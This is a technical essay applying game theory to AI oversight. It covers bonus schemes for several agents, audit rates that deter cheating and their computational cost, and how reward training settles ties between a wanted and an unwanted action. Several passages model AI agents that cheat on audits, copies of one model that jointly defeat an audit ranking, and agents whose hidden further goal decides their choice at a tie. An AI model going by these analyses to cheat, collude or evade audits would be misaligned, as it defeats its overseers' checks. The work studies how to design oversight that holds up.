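Suppose the overseer offers A a bonus of either 4 or 2 with equal probability and tells B only these odds. B knows that A will work if offered 4, so B believes A will work with probability at least 0.5 and needs a bonus of only $4/(1+0.5)$, or about 2.67. Since B works, A also works when offered 2. The expected total is 5.67 instead of 6, because A's average bonus falls from 4 to 3 while B's rises only from 2 to 2.67. Raising the probability that the other agent works from 0 to 0.5 reduces an agent's required bonus by 1.33, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduces the bonus by only another 0.67.

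To spread the assurance evenly, the overseer secretly draws a whole number $\ell$ between 1 and $m$. It gives one agent the number $\ell$ and the other $\ell+1$, flipping a fair coin to decide which agent gets which. Each agent sees only its own number and bonus. The bonus is slightly more than 4 for an agent with number 1, slightly more than 2 for one with number $m+1$, and slightly more than 2.67 for all others.

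An agent with number 1 works whatever the other does. An agent with number 2 knows that the other has number 1 or 3 with equal probability, so it is at least 50 percent sure that the other works, and 2.67 is enough. An agent with number 3 can then count on number 2, and the argument continues up to $m+1$. The expected total is

$$\frac{16}{3}+\frac{2}{3m},$$

which is 6 for $m=1$, 5.4 for $m=10$ and close to 5.33 for large $m$. No scheme in which each agent's bonus depends only on its own number can guarantee joint work for less than 5.33. As the scheme approaches this limit, identical agents get nearly identical bonuses, and Halac and colleagues prove that unequal pay is then strictly worse for the principal.

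Secrecy reduces the extra cost of caution from 2 to 1.33, but Halac and colleagues note that the saving disappears if the agents can prove their terms to each other. The overseer must also commit to the lottery in advance. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium if offers are private and an agent that gets an unexpected one doesn't change its beliefs about the others. For large $m$, the guarantee also depends on a long chain of reasoning, since an agent with number 50 works only because of what it concludes about the 49 lower numbers.

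Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, avoids secrecy by letting agents reveal their intentions through their choice of contract. In the project example, A publicly chooses one of two contracts. "Collaborate" offers both agents a bonus of 2.1. "Monopolize" offers A 4.15 and B nothing, so B shirks and A gets 1.075 by working alone. If A chose to collaborate and then shirked, it would get at most 1.05, which is less than it would get by monopolizing. B can therefore infer that if A chooses to collaborate, it intends to work, and B works too. This gives A 1.1, so collaborating is A's best choice, and the overseer pays only 4.2.

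Yuan proves that this outcome is the only one left after agents repeatedly discard strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. But the game also has a bad subgame perfect equilibrium, in which A monopolizes because it expects both agents to shirk after "collaborate". An overseer can therefore pay almost the optimistic price if it trusts B to infer correctly from the option A turned down, but the mechanism doesn't help if the overseer requires every equilibrium to be good.

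### The pessimistic model with several followers

The overseer so far had one aim, joint work, and wanted the cheapest way to secure it. In the general problem it compares all designs by the worst equilibrium that each allows. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, study this problem for followers that choose simultaneously and don't randomize. Let $NE(x)$ be the set of equilibria among the agents under design $x$, where $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ lists their actions. The pessimistic overseer solves

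$$\sup_x\ \min_{y\in NE(x)}u_O(x,y),$$

and the optimistic one maximizes over both $x$ and $y$. If the agents have no equilibrium in definite actions under some design, Coniglio and colleagues treat the overseer's payoff there as minus infinity. They don't suppose that real followers would agree on the best or worst equilibrium. The two problems simply give the range of payoffs that the leader may face.

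A tie can suddenly add a bad equilibrium to the set of equilibria, just as it could add a bad response to the set of best responses with one agent. In one of their games, the overseer takes its second action with probability $x$, agent A picks a row, and agent B picks a column. Each cell lists the payoffs of the overseer, A and B.

| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|
| A: top | 0, $1-x$, $1-x$ | $5+5x$, 2, 2 |
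| A: bottom | 1, ½, ½ | 0, $1-x$, $1-x$ |

Top-right is always a strict equilibrium. At bottom-left, an agent that deviates alone gets $1-x$ instead of ½, so bottom-left is also an equilibrium when $x$ is at least ½. The pessimistic payoff is therefore $5+5x$ when $x$ is below ½ and 1 otherwise. No design attains the supremum of 7.5, but an overseer can secure 7.45 by choosing $x=0.49$.

The optimistic overseer chooses $x=1$ and expects 10. With one agent and randomly drawn payoffs, the optimistic and pessimistic values are almost always equal. Here they differ by 2.5, and the difference isn't due to a coincidence in the payoffs. At $x=1$, an agent who is the only one to deviate from the bad equilibrium loses ½, so both equilibria would remain if every payoff changed by 0.01. The argument from small adjustments, the main defence of optimism for a single agent, therefore doesn't apply to several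 agents.

A small adjustment can even make matters worse. Coniglio and colleagues construct a second game in which one equilibrium exists under every design $x$ and another exists only at $x=½$. For one choice of payoffs, the first is worth $1+9x$ to the overseer and the second is worth 20. The optimistic overseer chooses $x=½$, but any small departure from ½ eliminates the second equilibrium and leaves a payoff of about 5.5. The cautious overseer chooses $x=1$ and gets 10. To find that design, it has to solve the pessimistic problem from the start, which is much harder with several followers than with one.

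### Many AI agents, and copies of one model

*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) applies contract theory directly to AI teams, but its main model has only one equilibrium. Measured output is the sum of the agents' efforts plus noise, and each agent gets a fixed share of that output, so an agent's best effort doesn't depend on what the others do. The other papers are about firms and workers or abstract games, so applying their results to AI systems is an inference.

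The ranked bonuses strain the developer's resources only if the reward is something scarce, such as computing time or money. If the reward is just a number in a training signal, the developer can set it to 4.1 for both agents.

Ranking may also help when scarce audits have to deter several agents. Suppose cheating always raises an alarm, but the overseer can investigate only one alarm per period, and an investigation exposes the cheater with probability 0.15. As in the audit game, an agent gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 9 if caught. A lone cheater expects −0.5. If both agents cheat and the overseer picks an alarm at random, each is caught with probability 0.075 and expects 0.25. Joint compliance and joint cheating are therefore both strict equilibria. The overseer can remove the joint cheating equilibrium without additional audits by announcing that it will always investigate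 A's alarm first. A then expects −0.5 from cheating whatever B does, so A complies. This leaves B facing the full 0.15 risk, so B complies too.

The choices of copies of one model may be correlated, since identical copies in similar situations are likely to do the same thing. This makes it less likely that one works while another shirks, but the overseer still doesn't know whether they will all work or all shirk. Several copies may also fail at once, so the overseer can't count on some to make up for the others.

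The bonus needed also depends on how the copies reason. Suppose each copy in the project example treats its own choice as determining what both will do. It then compares $b-1$ from working with $b/4$ from shirking, and works for any bonus above 1.33. Winter's slides imply the same total, about 2.67, for a single agent that handles both tasks. But a copy that takes the other's action as given shirks at a bonus of 1.4, whether the other works or shirks. The overseer shouldn't rely on the lower bonus without evidence about how the copies reason.

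Agents that can agree on a joint plan would also avoid the bad equilibrium in the project example, because with bonuses of 2.1 each gets 1.1 if both work and about 0.53 if both shirk. Winter proves that if agents can depart from an equilibrium together, equal bonuses at the lowest level are enough even when returns are increasing.

The same ability can make the audit ranking fail. If both agents cheat, A expects −0.5 and B gains 1, since the overseer uses its one investigation on A. Together they expect 0.5, compared with 0 for complying. Copies that pursue a common goal, or agents that can compensate each other, would therefore cheat despite the ranking. To deter them, the overseer would have to raise the chance of exposure from 0.15 to more than 0.2, the same level needed to deter separate agents without a ranking.

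## Computing and learning a cautious design

The examples so far were small enough to solve by hand, but an overseer with dozens of possible checks, facing an agent with dozens of possible actions, needs an algorithm. How much computation that algorithm requires depends on what the overseer assumes about ties and near-ties.

### Exact ties

An optimistic overseer can choose the tied response as well as the design. It can therefore fix one of the agent's actions, find the best design under which that action is a best response, and repeat this for every action. Let $x_i$ be the probability with which the overseer takes its own action $i$. For each agent action $y$ it solves

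$$\max_x\ \sum_i x_i\,u_O(i,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,[u_A(i,y)-u_A(i,y')]\ge 0\ \text{ for every } y',$$

where the $x_i$ are at least zero and add up to 1. This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves very large ones quickly. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, trace the method to a 2006 paper by Conitzer and Sandholm. The audit game needs two programs. The one for cheating has a best value of −9.6 and the one for complying has a best value of −0.1, so the overseer chooses the second.

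A pessimistic overseer can't choose the response at a tie, but it can break the tie if the action is inducible. A second linear program tests this by finding the largest margin $\mu$ with which any design makes the agent prefer $y$:

$$\max_{x,\,\mu}\ \mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,[u_A(i,y)-u_A(i,y')]\ge \mu\ \text{ for every } y'\ne y.$$

If the answer is positive, $y$ is inducible. The overseer then solves the first program for the inducible actions only, and the highest value it finds is the pessimistic supremum $L$. The test also yields the design that the overseer should mix in to break the tie. (Treating payoff-equivalent actions as a group still leaves a linear program.)

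In von Stengel and Zamir's game with a dominated action, the largest margin for Left is zero, so the overseer drops Left. The linear program for Right gives 5, the pessimistic value. With $n$ agent actions, handling exact ties cautiously takes at most $2n$ linear programs instead of $n$.

These counts assume that the overseer can list its own actions. An overseer that audits 10 tasks out of 100 can choose them in about 17 trillion ways. If it can combine audits freely, it can work with 100 audit rates instead, one per task, because the payoffs depend only on those rates.

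### Near-ties

Guarding against near-ties is much harder. Suppose the overseer wants a design that holds for any loss below $\delta$. It can start by guessing the agent's best response $y^*$ and the near-best response $\bar y$ that is worst for the overseer. Every action $y$ must then satisfy one of two conditions:

$$u_A(x,y)\le u_A(x,y^*)-\delta\qquad\text{or}\qquad u_O(x,y)\ge u_O(x,\bar y).$$

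For each action, either the agent would lose at least $\delta$ by taking it, or it is no worse for the overseer than $\bar y$. Both conditions are linear, but the overseer must choose which one to impose on each action, and $n$ actions allow up to $2^n$ combinations. This choice doesn't arise with exact ties, because a tiny step towards an inducible action removes all the other best responses at once.

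Gan and colleagues describe an exact method that solves a linear program for every possible set of near-best responses and every choice of $y^*$ and $\bar y$ within it, for a total of $n(n+1)2^{n-2}$ programs. They also prove that finding a design within $1/(2n)$ of the best guaranteed payoff is NP-hard when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do this for every game in time polynomial in the size of the game.

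Their proof starts from a known hard puzzle, which we can describe in terms of tests. There are $3k$ behaviours to check and a list of tests, each covering three of them. The question is whether some $k$ tests cover every behaviour exactly once. In the corresponding game, the overseer divides its probability among the tests, and the agent has three kinds of action:

- One harmless action is always best for the agent, or tied for best, and gives the overseer $1/k$.
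- Each behaviour has an action that gives the overseer nothing. It is near-best unless the tests covering that behaviour have a total probability of about $1/k$.
- Each test has an action that gives the overseer the probability of that test. It becomes near-best once this probability exceeds a tiny threshold.

The actions for behaviours force the overseer to cover every behaviour, and the actions for tests stop it from spreading its probability thinly over many tests. To get $1/k$, it must use each test either almost never or with a probability of about $1/k$, so it can use only $k$ of them. It can get $1/k$ if and only if an exact cover exists. Otherwise, it gets at most about half as much.

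With 50 agent actions, $1/(2n)$ is a hundredth of the payoff range. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast method for a fixed, coarser accuracy such as a tenth, and Gan and colleagues left that question open. They do give a method for any fixed accuracy $\varepsilon$ whose running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. It uses a grid of designs whose probabilities are multiples of $1/k$, where

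$$k=\left\lceil\frac{\log 2n}{2\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil.$$

For every design, some grid design gives the overseer almost the same payoff from each agent action. The agent's near-best responses may still differ between the two designs, so the method also searches the region around each grid design. The grid method is mainly of theoretical interest because, with ten actions on each side and an accuracy of 0.1, the grid has about 140 trillion designs, while the exact method needs only 28,160 linear programs.

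A simple shortcut, often good enough, is to replace the zero on the right of the first linear program's constraint with $\delta$, so that the agent must prefer $y$ by at least that margin. This again takes one program per action. If the inducibility gap $\Delta$ exceeds $\delta$, the result is within $\delta/\Delta$ of the best robust design, by the mixture argument of Gan and colleagues, so the hard cases are those in which the overseer needs a margin that is large compared with the gap. In the audit game with $\delta=0.1$, the shortcut gives the best robust rate, 11 percent. It isn't always exact, because it never keeps a tie. In the earlier game where the best robust design kept a harmless tie worth 0.9, it would give only 0.8.

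### Why contracts are easier

Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that an overseer can compute the best robust contract in polynomial time, even though the same pair of conditions applies to every action. The difference is that a payment moves money from one party to the other. Whatever the contract $t$, the two parties' payoffs from an action $y$ add up to its surplus, $s_y=E_y[r]-c_y$. The overseer's condition therefore becomes another upper limit on the agent's payoff:

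$$u_A(t,y)\le u_A(t,y^*)-\delta\qquad\text{or}\qquad u_A(t,y)\le s_y-u_O(t,\bar y).$$

Only the looser of these limits matters, and the first is looser when

$$s_y\le u_A(t,y^*)+u_O(t,\bar y)-\delta.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every action, so if the overseer sorts the actions by surplus, a single cut-off determines which of two conditions each action must meet. Actions below the cut-off must leave the agent worse off by at least $\delta$, and actions above it must be at least as good for the overseer as $\bar y$. With $n$ actions, the cut-off has only $n+1$ possible positions.

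In the bonus example with $\delta=0.01$ and a bonus of 0.42, the cut-off is $0.178+0.522-0.01=0.69$. Careless work has a surplus of 0.4, so the contract must make the agent lose at least 0.01 by being careless, which it just does. (One lemma in the paper attaches the two conditions to the wrong sides of the cut-off, which would exclude this contract. The order given here follows from the inequality above.)

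Without payments, the sum of the two payoffs from an action changes with the design, so the actions have no fixed order. The boundaries between cases, which are parallel with contracts, can then run in different directions and divide the designs into exponentially many regions. The table shows how many linear programs each method needs.

| Agent's actions | Optimistic | Pessimistic, exact ties | Robust contract | Robust design without payments |
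|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 150 | 240 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 1,100 | 28,160 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 8,400 | 110 million |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 127,500 | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

### Several agents

With several agents, the pessimistic problem becomes hard even without near-ties. If the agents don't randomize, an optimistic overseer can solve one linear program for each combination of their actions, requiring that no agent would gain by deviating alone. A pessimistic overseer must also ensure that no worse combination is an equilibrium, which means choosing, for each one, an agent who will gain by deviating.

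Coniglio and colleagues prove that this pessimistic problem is NP-hard with two followers. With three or more followers and payoffs between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a loss below any constant smaller than 1, unless P = NP. The optimistic version can still be solved in polynomial time. If the followers may randomize, both versions are hard even to approximate. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Find Stackelberg-Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Markov Games*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) therefore assume that the overseer has a subroutine that solves the game, and study only how much data the overseer needs.

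### Continuous designs

When both parties choose from a continuous range, the overseer can't go through the agent's actions one by one. Stein and Zemkoho point out that the pessimistic problem has three levels. The agent minimizes its own cost $f(x,y)$. An imaginary opponent then picks, from the agent's tied best responses, the one with the highest cost $F(x,y)$ for the overseer. The overseer chooses $x$ to minimize that cost. Under the optimistic assumption, the upper two levels both minimize $F$, so they merge into one.

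Many methods replace the lower levels with the conditions that an optimum must satisfy. These include complementarity conditions, which bring back a choice for every constraint between holding with equality and having a zero multiplier. Other methods use the agent's lowest possible cost as a function of the design, but this function usually has no formula. A third group smooths the worst-case cost and follows its slope downhill. Stein and Zemkoho warn that where this cost jumps, such a method is likely to end at an optimistic solution.

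Their own reformulation, published in August 2026, has a single level and avoids both complementarity conditions and the agent's lowest-cost function. Let $g(x,y)\le 0$ describe the limits on the agent's actions. Leaving out equality constraints, the overseer solves

$$\min_{x,y,z,u,w}\ F(x,y)-u^\top g(x,y)-w\,[f(x,y)-f(x,z)]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad g(x,z)\le 0,\quad u,w\ge 0,\quad \nabla_yF-\nabla_yg\,u-w\,\nabla_yf=0.$$

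Here $z$ is an action available to the agent, and $w$ is the weight on any loss the agent accepts compared with $z$. By Wolfe duality, every solution that satisfies the constraints gives an upper limit on the overseer's worst-case cost at $x$, and the lowest such limit equals that cost. The opponent's maximization therefore becomes a minimization, which can be combined with the overseer's own.

The method assumes that $F$ is concave in the agent's action and that $f$ and $g$ are convex in it. It also assumes that every design has a worst best response and that the constraints meet a mild regularity condition. Problems in which all three functions are linear in the agent's action qualify, including the example in which an overseer rewards an agent's care. There $F=x-y$ and $f=-xy$, and the new problem reduces to

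$$\min\ x+u-wxz\quad\text{subject to}\quad wx\le 1+u,$$

with $x$ and $z$ between 0 and 1 and $u$ and $w$ at least zero. For a positive weight $x$, the best values are $z=1$, $u=0$ and $w=1/x$, which give $x-1$. At $x=0$ the term containing $w$ vanishes and the lowest value is 0. These are exactly the worst-case costs calculated earlier, including the jump.

There is still no best design, because $w$ grows without limit as the weight shrinks. Stein and Zemkoho use a similar example to show that their reformulation inherits this problem. If the overseer guards against losses of up to $\varepsilon$, the same duality adds $w\varepsilon$ to the objective, which becomes $x-1+\varepsilon/x$, as before.

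Stein and Zemkoho tested the reformulation on six small problems from the literature. It found the known best design in all six, in about a second on average, while two methods based on complementarity conditions succeeded in four and three, respectively. They conclude that pessimistic problems need not be inherently harder than optimistic ones, but six small problems are weak evidence for this. The reformulation's objective contains products of variables even if the original problem is linear, so a solver may stop at a design that is only locally best.

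### Learning the agent's payoffs

An overseer that has to estimate the agent's payoffs can't tell exact ties from near-ties. Bai and colleagues study an overseer that can try any combination of its own and the agent's actions and observe a noisy payoff for each party. They show that no amount of data is enough for every game.

We can again describe their example as oversight. The overseer chooses between a thorough check, which is always worth ½ to it, and a light check, which is worth 1 if the agent complies and 0 if it cheats. Under the light check, one of these actions gives the agent 0.5005 on average and the other gives it 0.4995, but the overseer doesn't know which is which. If each observed payoff is either 0 or 1, finding out which action gives the agent more takes on the order of a million observations. A smaller difference would take even more, so for any number of observations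 there is a game in which every method has at least a one-in-three chance of losing ½.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the overseer should aim for less. They define a gap that, in the notation used here, is essentially

$$\text{gap}_\varepsilon=L-R(\varepsilon),$$

the price of guarding against losses of up to $\varepsilon$ instead of only exact ties. In the example it is ½. They prove that about $mn/\varepsilon^2$ observations, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to get within $\text{gap}_\varepsilon+\varepsilon$ of the pessimistic supremum, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of actions for overseer and agent. No method can do much better in general.

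The algorithm estimates all the payoffs and then guards against every action whose estimated payoff to the agent is within $\tfrac34\varepsilon$ of the best. With randomized designs, guarding against such near-ties is NP-hard. Von Stengel and Zamir's fast method doesn't help, because it works only for exact best responses. An optimistic version of the algorithm runs in polynomial time and needs about as much data, but its guarantee depends on a different gap, which is how much the overseer can lose if the response it relies on is only nearly the agent's best.

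In the audit game, suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the estimates are perfect. The pessimistic algorithm chooses to audit just over 10.75 percent of the work, and the overseer gets about −0.11. The optimistic algorithm counts complying as a possible response even if it gives the agent 0.075 less than cheating, so it chooses to audit only 9.25 percent. The agent then strictly prefers to cheat, and the overseer gets −9.63. The theorem allows for this because the optimistic gap in this game is about 9.5 however small $\varepsilon$ is, while the pessimistic gap is only $\varepsilon/10$.

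### How much data the overseer needs

Gan and colleagues improve on this result by using the inducibility gap. If every estimate is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the overseer can allow for the errors by computing a robust design with a margin of $\delta+2\varepsilon$. The design's true guaranteed payoff is at least

$$R(\delta+4\varepsilon)-2\varepsilon.$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the bound $R(\delta)\ge H-\delta/\Delta$ limits what the overseer can lose. An overseer facing an exactly optimizing agent then gets within about $4\varepsilon/\Delta+2\varepsilon$ of the optimistic payoff $H$. It can compute the design in polynomial time if the margin is small enough compared with $\Delta$. In the example of Bai and colleagues, $\Delta$ is zero, so the improvement doesn't apply.

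The procedure of Gan and colleagues tries each pair of actions $\log(2mn/\iota)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ times, where $\iota$ sets the chance of error. With $\iota=0.05$ and payoffs between 0 and 1, all the estimates for both parties are accurate with a probability of at least 90 percent after these numbers of observations:

| Actions (overseer × agent) | Accuracy 0.1 | Accuracy 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
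| 10 × 10 | 41,000 | 4.1 million |
| 100 × 100 | 6.4 million | 640 million |

These figures are for the accuracy of the estimates, not of the overseer's payoff. To keep the overall loss below $\eta$, the overseer needs an $\varepsilon$ of roughly $\eta\Delta/4$ when $\Delta$ is small, so a gap one tenth as large requires about a hundred times as much data. Gan and colleagues show that the difficulty is real. For any number of observations $T$ and a margin $\delta$ below $\Delta$, there is a game in which every method has at least a one-in-three chance of losing

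$$\frac{1/\sqrt T}{\Delta-\delta+1/\sqrt T}$$

or more. If $\Delta$ exceeds $\delta$ by 0.1, this is 0.09 after 10,000 observations and 0.01 after a million. If $\delta$ is at least $\Delta$, the loss is ½ however much data the overseer collects.

Learning can take far fewer observations when actions are similar. If each party's payoff is a linear function of $d$ known features of the actions, Bai and colleagues need only about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ observations. With ten features, that is a hundredth of the number for 100 actions on each side, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Learning takes more observations when an agent acts over a sequence of steps. For an agent with $S$ possible states and $H$ steps (here $H$ is a number of steps, not a payoff), their bound grows as $H^5S^2mn/\varepsilon^2$.

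Zhong and colleagues study a Markov game in which the overseer also acts at every step. They assume the overseer knows the payoffs but not how actions change the state, and that the agents care only about the current step. Under the optimistic assumption, the overseer's average loss over $K$ episodes shrinks in proportion to $H^2\sqrt{d^3/K}$. With ten steps, ten features and a total payoff between −10 and 10, reducing the average loss to 1 takes about 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

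The pessimistic version has the same rate but needs a stronger assumption, that only the overseer's actions affect the next state. Under this assumption, the worst tied response is the one that hurts the overseer most at the current step, which the overseer can work out from the known payoffs. If the agents' actions also affect the next state, a response that is harmless now may hurt the overseer later, and the overseer would have to learn these later effects before it could tell which response is worst. Zhong and colleagues note that if the agents' actions have a small influence of size $\varrho$ on the next state, this adds a loss of order $\varrho$ per step, which more data does not remove.

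The estimates of Bai and colleagues and of Gan and colleagues also require the overseer to be able to make the agent take any action and to observe the agent's payoff. A developer can do this with a reward it computes during training, but the trained system's behaviour may not maximize that reward. Overseers often see much less. In the problem Bacchiocchi and colleagues study, the overseer sees only the result of each contract, and the agent's costs and abilities vary at random from round to round. Their algorithm tries contracts from a grid, and its average loss after $T$ rounds is of order $T^{-1/(2(m+1))}$, where $m$ is now the number of possible outcomes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes a million rounds to reach an average loss of 0.1 with two outcomes and a trillion with five. An earlier lower bound, which they show still applies, implies that any method needs at least about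 10,000 rounds with two outcomes and 10 million with five. A robust contract that is easy to compute when the overseer knows the agent's options can therefore be very slow to learn from results alone.

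## What an AI system does when it is indifferent

An overseer that knew an agent's payoffs exactly still couldn't use them to predict its choice between tied options, because those options have equal payoffs. In an AI system, the choice could instead depend on a tendency left over from training, a goal that the overseer's model omits, or chance, and these lead to quite different behaviour.

### Models between the extremes

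Mallozzi and Morgan proposed a middle course between the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions, which Caruso and colleagues describe under the name "intermediate Stackelberg problem". The overseer assigns a probability $p(y\mid x)$ to each tied response and looks for the design with the best average:

$$\sup_x\ \sum_{y\in BR(x)}p(y\mid x)\,u_O(x,y).$$

The result lies between the pessimistic and optimistic values. A simpler version puts weight only on the best and worst tied responses, and the weight on the best one measures how far the agent cooperates.

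In one example, the leader chooses $x$ between −1 and 1 to minimize $x+y$, and the follower is always indifferent between $y=x^2$ and $y=-x^2$. If the follower picks the unfavourable $x^2$ with probability $\alpha$, the expected value of $x+y$ is $x+(2\alpha-1)x^2$. The best choice is $x=-1$ for every $\alpha$ up to 3/4. A leader that knows only that $\alpha$ is between 0.1 and 0.7 should therefore choose $x=-1$, although the expected value could be anywhere from −1.8 to −0.6.

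The odds matter more when optimistic and cautious assumptions lead to different designs, as in the patrol with four fixed routes. The optimistic design there leaves all four targets tied. It is worth $-\frac43+g$ to the defender if the attacker picks the target best for the defender with probability $g$ and the worst one otherwise. The cautious design secures almost $-\frac12$, so the optimistic one is better only if $g$ is above about 5/6. Under the optimistic design, an attacker that chose at random among the four targets would leave the defender with −0.92.

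If an indifferent agent chooses between actions at fixed odds, those odds apply only at the exact tie, so an agent that cheats half the time at an audit rate of 10 percent stops completely at 10.001 percent. Quantal response models remove this jump by making better actions more likely rather than certain. Tied actions are equally likely, and a small advantage shifts the odds only slightly. The weakness is that these odds depend on how the modeller counts actions. If the agent can cheat in two ways, each as good for it as complying, the predicted chance of cheating at the tie rises from one half to two thirds. For a language model, a better starting point than equal odds is its behaviour before reward training, which a developer can measure.

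### What reward training does to a tie

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, an automated grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. Let $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ be the probabilities of output $y$ under the new model and the reference model, and let $R(y)$ be its reward. Training then aims to maximize

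$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero. With a multiplier $\kappa$ for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, this gives

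$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\kappa=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Let $a$ be the action the overseer wants and $b$ the unwanted one, and let $m=R(a)-R(b)$ be the reward margin between them. Dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}=\frac{\pi_0(b)}{\pi_0(a)}\,e^{-m/\beta}.$$

If the rewards are tied, $m$ is zero and the odds stay exactly as they were in the reference model. Training with this objective therefore breaks a tie neither for the overseer nor against it. A margin shifts the odds by an amount that depends on its size relative to $\beta$:

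| Share of the unwanted action in the reference model | Share at a tie | Share with a margin of $\beta$ | Margin that brings it down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 76.8% | 6.8$\beta$ |
| 50% | 50% | 26.9% | 4.6$\beta$ |
| 10% | 10% | 3.9% | 2.4$\beta$ |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4% | none |

The factor of 4.6 is the natural logarithm of 99, since the odds have to fall from 1:1 to 1:99. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the required margin is 0.46, almost half the range. Quantal response is the special case in which the reference model makes all actions equally likely and $\lambda=1/\beta$.

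Suppose a developer uses the agent's payoffs in the audit game as rewards, with $\beta=0.1$. If the reference model cheats half the time, the overseer's best audit rate is 17 percent and its payoff is about −0.18, as in the earlier quantal response result. If the reference model cheats one time in a hundred, the best rate falls to about 12.3 percent and the payoff rises to about −0.13. Even at an audit rate of exactly 10 percent, the overseer's payoff with this second model is about −0.2, far better than the −9.6 under pessimistic tie-breaking.

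The required margin depends on the penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a penalty that takes the divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the reference model's outputs. Under the paper's formula for the optimum, a tie again preserves the reference odds, but reducing the probability of the unwanted action from 50 to 1 percent requires a margin of about 49.5$\beta$.

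Without a penalty, the objective does not favour the reference odds. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to another. If a policy divides its choices evenly between two tied actions, adding 0.001 to the reward for one of them raises that action's probability from 50 to 100 percent. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and has the same effect as a penalty with an even reference, prevents this jump. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability rises only to 50.25 percent. Xu considers ties common in reasoning tasks because many lines of reasoning reach the same correct answer. Developers can also use this sensitivity to decide between answers that would otherwise score the same, by adding a small penalty for length or a small bonus for correct formatting.

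All this concerns the optimum, which actual training may not reach. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how some standard learning rules, in the limit of very small learning steps, follow the replicator dynamics, in which each action's share grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Two tied actions grow at the same rate, so the ratio of their shares stays constant even without a penalty.

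Larger models and larger steps may behave less predictably. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers pass-or-fail rewards, under which all passing outputs are tied. It predicts that when $\beta$ is small, a model that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly will concentrate on fewer and fewer of the passing outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward. A KL penalty counteracts the collapse but does not remove its cause. If training collapses onto one of two tied actions, an unwanted action that started with a probability of 10 percent could end up near 0 or 100 percent.

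The odds at a tie can also change because of rewards for something else, since the same parameters produce all of a model's behaviour. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait can spread even if the reward ignores it. Let $s$ measure the trait in an output, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

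$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s),$$

a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait becomes more common if it tends to accompany outputs that training favours.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correctness. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. An overseer that relies on a model being likely to break ties favourably should therefore measure that likelihood again after training.

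### An agent with a further goal

An agent may maximize the payoffs in the overseer's model and still have a goal that the model leaves out. Its full payoff can then be written as $u_A+\eta v$, where $v$ represents the further goal and $\eta$ is a small weight. When actions tie on $u_A$, the agent chooses the one with the highest $v$. However small $\eta$ is, the pessimistic assumption describes this agent exactly if its further goal conflicts with the overseer's, and the optimistic assumption does if the two goals agree.

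The table compares how often three agents cheat in the audit game. Two are reward-trained policies with $\beta=0.1$. The third always takes its best option, and cheating gives it an extra 0.05 that the overseer doesn't know about.

| Audit rate | Trained policy, reference cheats 50% | Trained policy, reference cheats 1% | Agent with a further goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 100% |
| 10.1% | 47.5% | 0.9% | 100% |
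| 11% | 26.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 15% | 0.7% | 0.007% | 0% |

Of the three agents, the one with a further goal is the most dangerous at the tie but the easiest to deter, because any margin above 0.05 stops its cheating completely. A trained policy cheats gradually less as the margin grows, but no finite margin reduces its cheating to exactly zero. An overseer that doesn't know which kind of agent it has needs a margin large enough for both.

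The two kinds of agent also carry different risks even when they cheat equally often on average. Suppose an overseer leaves 1,000 tasks at a tie. A trained policy that cheats 1 percent of the time will cheat on about ten of them. Now suppose the overseer is 99 percent sure that its agent has no goal that cheating would serve, and that such an agent would never cheat. The expected number is again ten, but now there is a 1 percent chance that the agent cheats on all 1,000 tasks. Copies of the same model would all cheat together.

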